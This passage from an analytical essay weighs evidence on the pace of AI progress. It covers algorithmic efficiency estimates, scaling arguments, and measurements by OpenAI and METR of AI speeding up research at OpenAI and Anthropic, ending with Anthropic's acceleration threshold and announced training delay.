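Constantin used these returns to predict on srconstantin in 2017 that more computing resources would keep improving performance. She wrote that the curve was "not going to bend upward", however, because deep learning algorithms "don't get smarter per GPU if you add more". She expected steady improvement in narrow AI from doing the same thing on a larger scale, "at least for a while".

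Her reason seems right for a fixed algorithm that gets more hardware. Neither AlphaGo's ratings nor the formula for language models suggests that returns keep growing as hardware is added. But researchers also change the algorithm. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the older version had used 48.

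The ECI offers a rough test of Constantin's forecast. Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after reasoning models appeared. ECI scores rose 6 points a year for models without reasoning, while the record score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Those rates are about 2.6 and 6 points per doubling of training compute, respectively. They leave out the extra compute reasoning models use when they answer. Still, progress on this index sped up, and faster growth in training compute can't explain it. Constantin was right about adding GPUs, but she was wrong to infer that overall progress would stay linear.

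Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one. If efficiency triples in a year while compute grows fivefold, the effect is the same as a fifteenfold increase in compute with the old method, or 3.9 doublings instead of 2.3. Estimates of this effect differ enormously:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over seven years at that rate |
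|---|---|---|
| Sceptical account, excluding the switch to transformers | About 1.3 times | About 6 times |
| Epoch AI, compute needed halves every 8 months | About 2.8 times | About 1,400 times |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in 2025 | About 4 times | About 16,000 times |

Ho and colleagues also estimated efficiency from their capability scores, and got figures that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

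The sceptical account is a blog post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author admits to having no experience of training language models. It argues that Epoch AI's figure comes mostly from one old improvement, the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. Transformers are more efficient than LSTMs, and their advantage grows with model size. Suppose a transformer is three times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 30 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A researcher who compares methods at each year's scale will find a tenfold improvement over those seven years, even if nobody changed the transformer.

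According to the post, Amodei may be counting some gains twice. For example, a company may buy more chips and find that it can use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%, because the chips have trouble exchanging data. If its engineers get the figure back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times as efficient. But an outsider who has already counted the extra chips as growth in compute should not count this gain again. These gains are also limited, because a company can never use more than 100% of its chips' capacity.

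As a check, the post compares GPT-2 from 2019 with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The post suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better training data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but the author chose them to fit that total and did not check them in detail.

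The criticism of Epoch AI's method is convincing, and it is also relevant to Constantin's forecast. Two algorithms can each give a straight line against the logarithm of compute but with different slopes, so switching from one to the other makes progress faster for years afterwards. The low estimate of 30% a year is less useful for predicting the pace of progress because it leaves out better data and the training that produces reasoning models. The post treats that training as important but impossible to express as a gain in efficiency, yet it is the most plausible cause of the bend in the ECI. Algorithmic progress may therefore be large without being a smooth exponential, which makes it harder to extrapolate.

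### Arguments for fast progress

People who expect fast progress have several independent arguments. Sutton based his "Bitter Lesson" (2019) on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In these fields, building in human knowledge brought quick gains, but methods based on search and learning later did better. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, fits this pattern very well.

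However, Sutton's lesson assumes that computation keeps getting much cheaper, and cheaper chips now account for only about a quarter of the yearly doublings in training compute. The rest comes from larger budgets, which companies can't increase forever. Human knowledge has also returned as training data written by experts, on which companies spend billions of dollars a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A skill that needs expert examples for every new field will spread more slowly than one that comes from compute alone.

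Gwern, who later judged Alexander's bet, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that networks gain abilities as they grow, even when nobody understands how to build those abilities. His main example was GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern's claim is a direct reply to Constantin's argument that nobody knows how to make a machine learn concepts. GPT-3 is better evidence for Gwern's claim than the networks of 2017 were, because it could do so many different things.

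Scaling of this kind needs more text as well as more compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute should train on 140 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, though with a very wide margin of error. Companies can also train models on text from other models, or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such reinforcement learning suits only some subjects, so a shortage of human text may reduce the range of subjects in which models improve before it slows progress overall.

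Another argument is that even steady progress can carry a system past people quickly if the difference between an ordinary person and an expert is small on the relevant scale. DeepMind's Go program beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. But some tasks take longer. A chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year takes 32 years to go from a weak club player's rating of 1,200 to a world champion's 2,800. Whether AI will pass through the human range quickly in a field such as scientific research depends on how fast it improves and on the width of that range, which nobody has measured on the ECI.

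Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo Zero and later joined Anthropic, argues that people mistake exponential growth for a plateau. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), he compared them with people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because cases were still few. A new model may seem only slightly better than the last in conversation, even as the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling. He predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

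Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon supports his forecast if a 50% chance of success is enough. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only about an hour, and few employers would leave a worker that unreliable alone all day. The comparison with an epidemic is also imperfect. Each infected person infects others, so cases multiply on their own until there is no one left to infect, while compute grows only as long as companies pay for more chips. AI progress can sustain itself in the same way only if AI helps produce better AI.

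### AI that improves AI

A single speed-up in research gives a steeper straight line. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain speeds up research again. Suppose that a company takes a year to gain 14 points on an index, and that every 14 points doubles the speed of its research. The next 14 points take six months, the 14 after that take three, and all later gains fit into the second year. If every 14 points also takes twice as much research as the last 14, because researchers have already used the easier ideas, the two effects cancel out and the company gains 14 points every year. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder.

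Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that a fairly simple program had overtaken centuries of human knowledge of Go in a few days. This showed how fast a machine can learn by practising against itself, but not that machines can improve their own methods, because DeepMind's programmers had written the learning algorithm and it never changed. AlphaGo Zero's rating also rose steeply at first and then much more slowly, so improvement through self-play does not have to accelerate.

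Amodei believes that AI systems have begun to speed up their own development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he wrote that this "is starting to happen across the industry". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his appeal to AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

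The strongest reason to expect a smaller effect is that research consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up only some of them. If it makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has used a related model to argue that the amount of code written at Anthropic can rise a lot while research speed rises much less, although some of his colleagues disagree. The limit also rises as models improve, because AI may now be able to do tasks that people had to do last year.

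### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a first set of figures on coding agents, which are models that write code, run it and act on the results. In mid-August the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. They still often needed help, since people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months.

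The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* counts tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates for different kinds of work are very uneven:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
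| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The figures for questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, which also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, agents complete 52% of them at the rates in the table. If researchers then assign three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the rate rises to about 66%, although no agent has improved. Such a shift could explain some of the increase since March, but the mix of tasks would have to change a lot to double the rate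 without any improvement in the models.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. By October, the median researcher's daily use was worth about $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. Asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. But people who depend on a tool every day may overestimate how much it speeds up the final result, and the cost of the agents is a better measure of activity than of progress. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* makes the same point about the other measures of activity in the report.

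The better evidence is how fast the models themselves improve. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, and the two organisations calculated their figures differently. The time that agents spent working for each researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. So far, most of this extra activity at OpenAI has not led to faster measured progress, though a faster pace may not show up yet because research done in October goes into models that appear months later.

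People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on safety and on later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some base-model researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

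### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for faster progress at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff examined internal test scores, training data and compute figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The size of the speed-up depends a great deal on the analysis:

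| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same kind of analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The last two rows come from Lorica's (2026) summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The figure of 1.4 matters because a company can speed up by catching up with others. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic grew unusually slowly in its early years. Together with OpenAI's 17%, this suggests that the industry as a whole has sped up by much less than a factor of two.

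The estimate also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, on the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The newest internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which makes a lasting acceleration more likely, but outsiders can't test those models.

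METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic without AI would still be working 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, suggests these could include new staff, new data or a research breakthrough.

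Outsiders can't easily judge the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

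One piece of evidence that did become public is weak. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because few people answered and people are bad at estimating such things. If the employees are right, a twelvefold gain in their productivity has at most doubled the pace of progress. Either they exaggerate, or the rest of the research process holds them back, or each improvement now takes much more work than before.

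METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. It also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. However, Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so the doubling may not extend to other abilities.

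### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

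On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that that model did not meet the threshold. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence that the pace has already doubled.

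Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. The assumption that it compounds is weakly supported, because METR found only one change of slope, in October 2025, which fits a single speed-up as well as it fits the start of a series. If AI research does accelerate itself, progress should be clearly faster in 2027 than in 2026, on a fixed set of tests and without a matching rise in compute.

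Anthropic's own decisions may make this feedback harder to measure. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next base model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, and that the essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. If the delay is real, slower progress in 2027 would not prove that the feedback is weak. Researchers would have to compare the speed of work between pauses, using data that Anthropic has so far mostly kept private.
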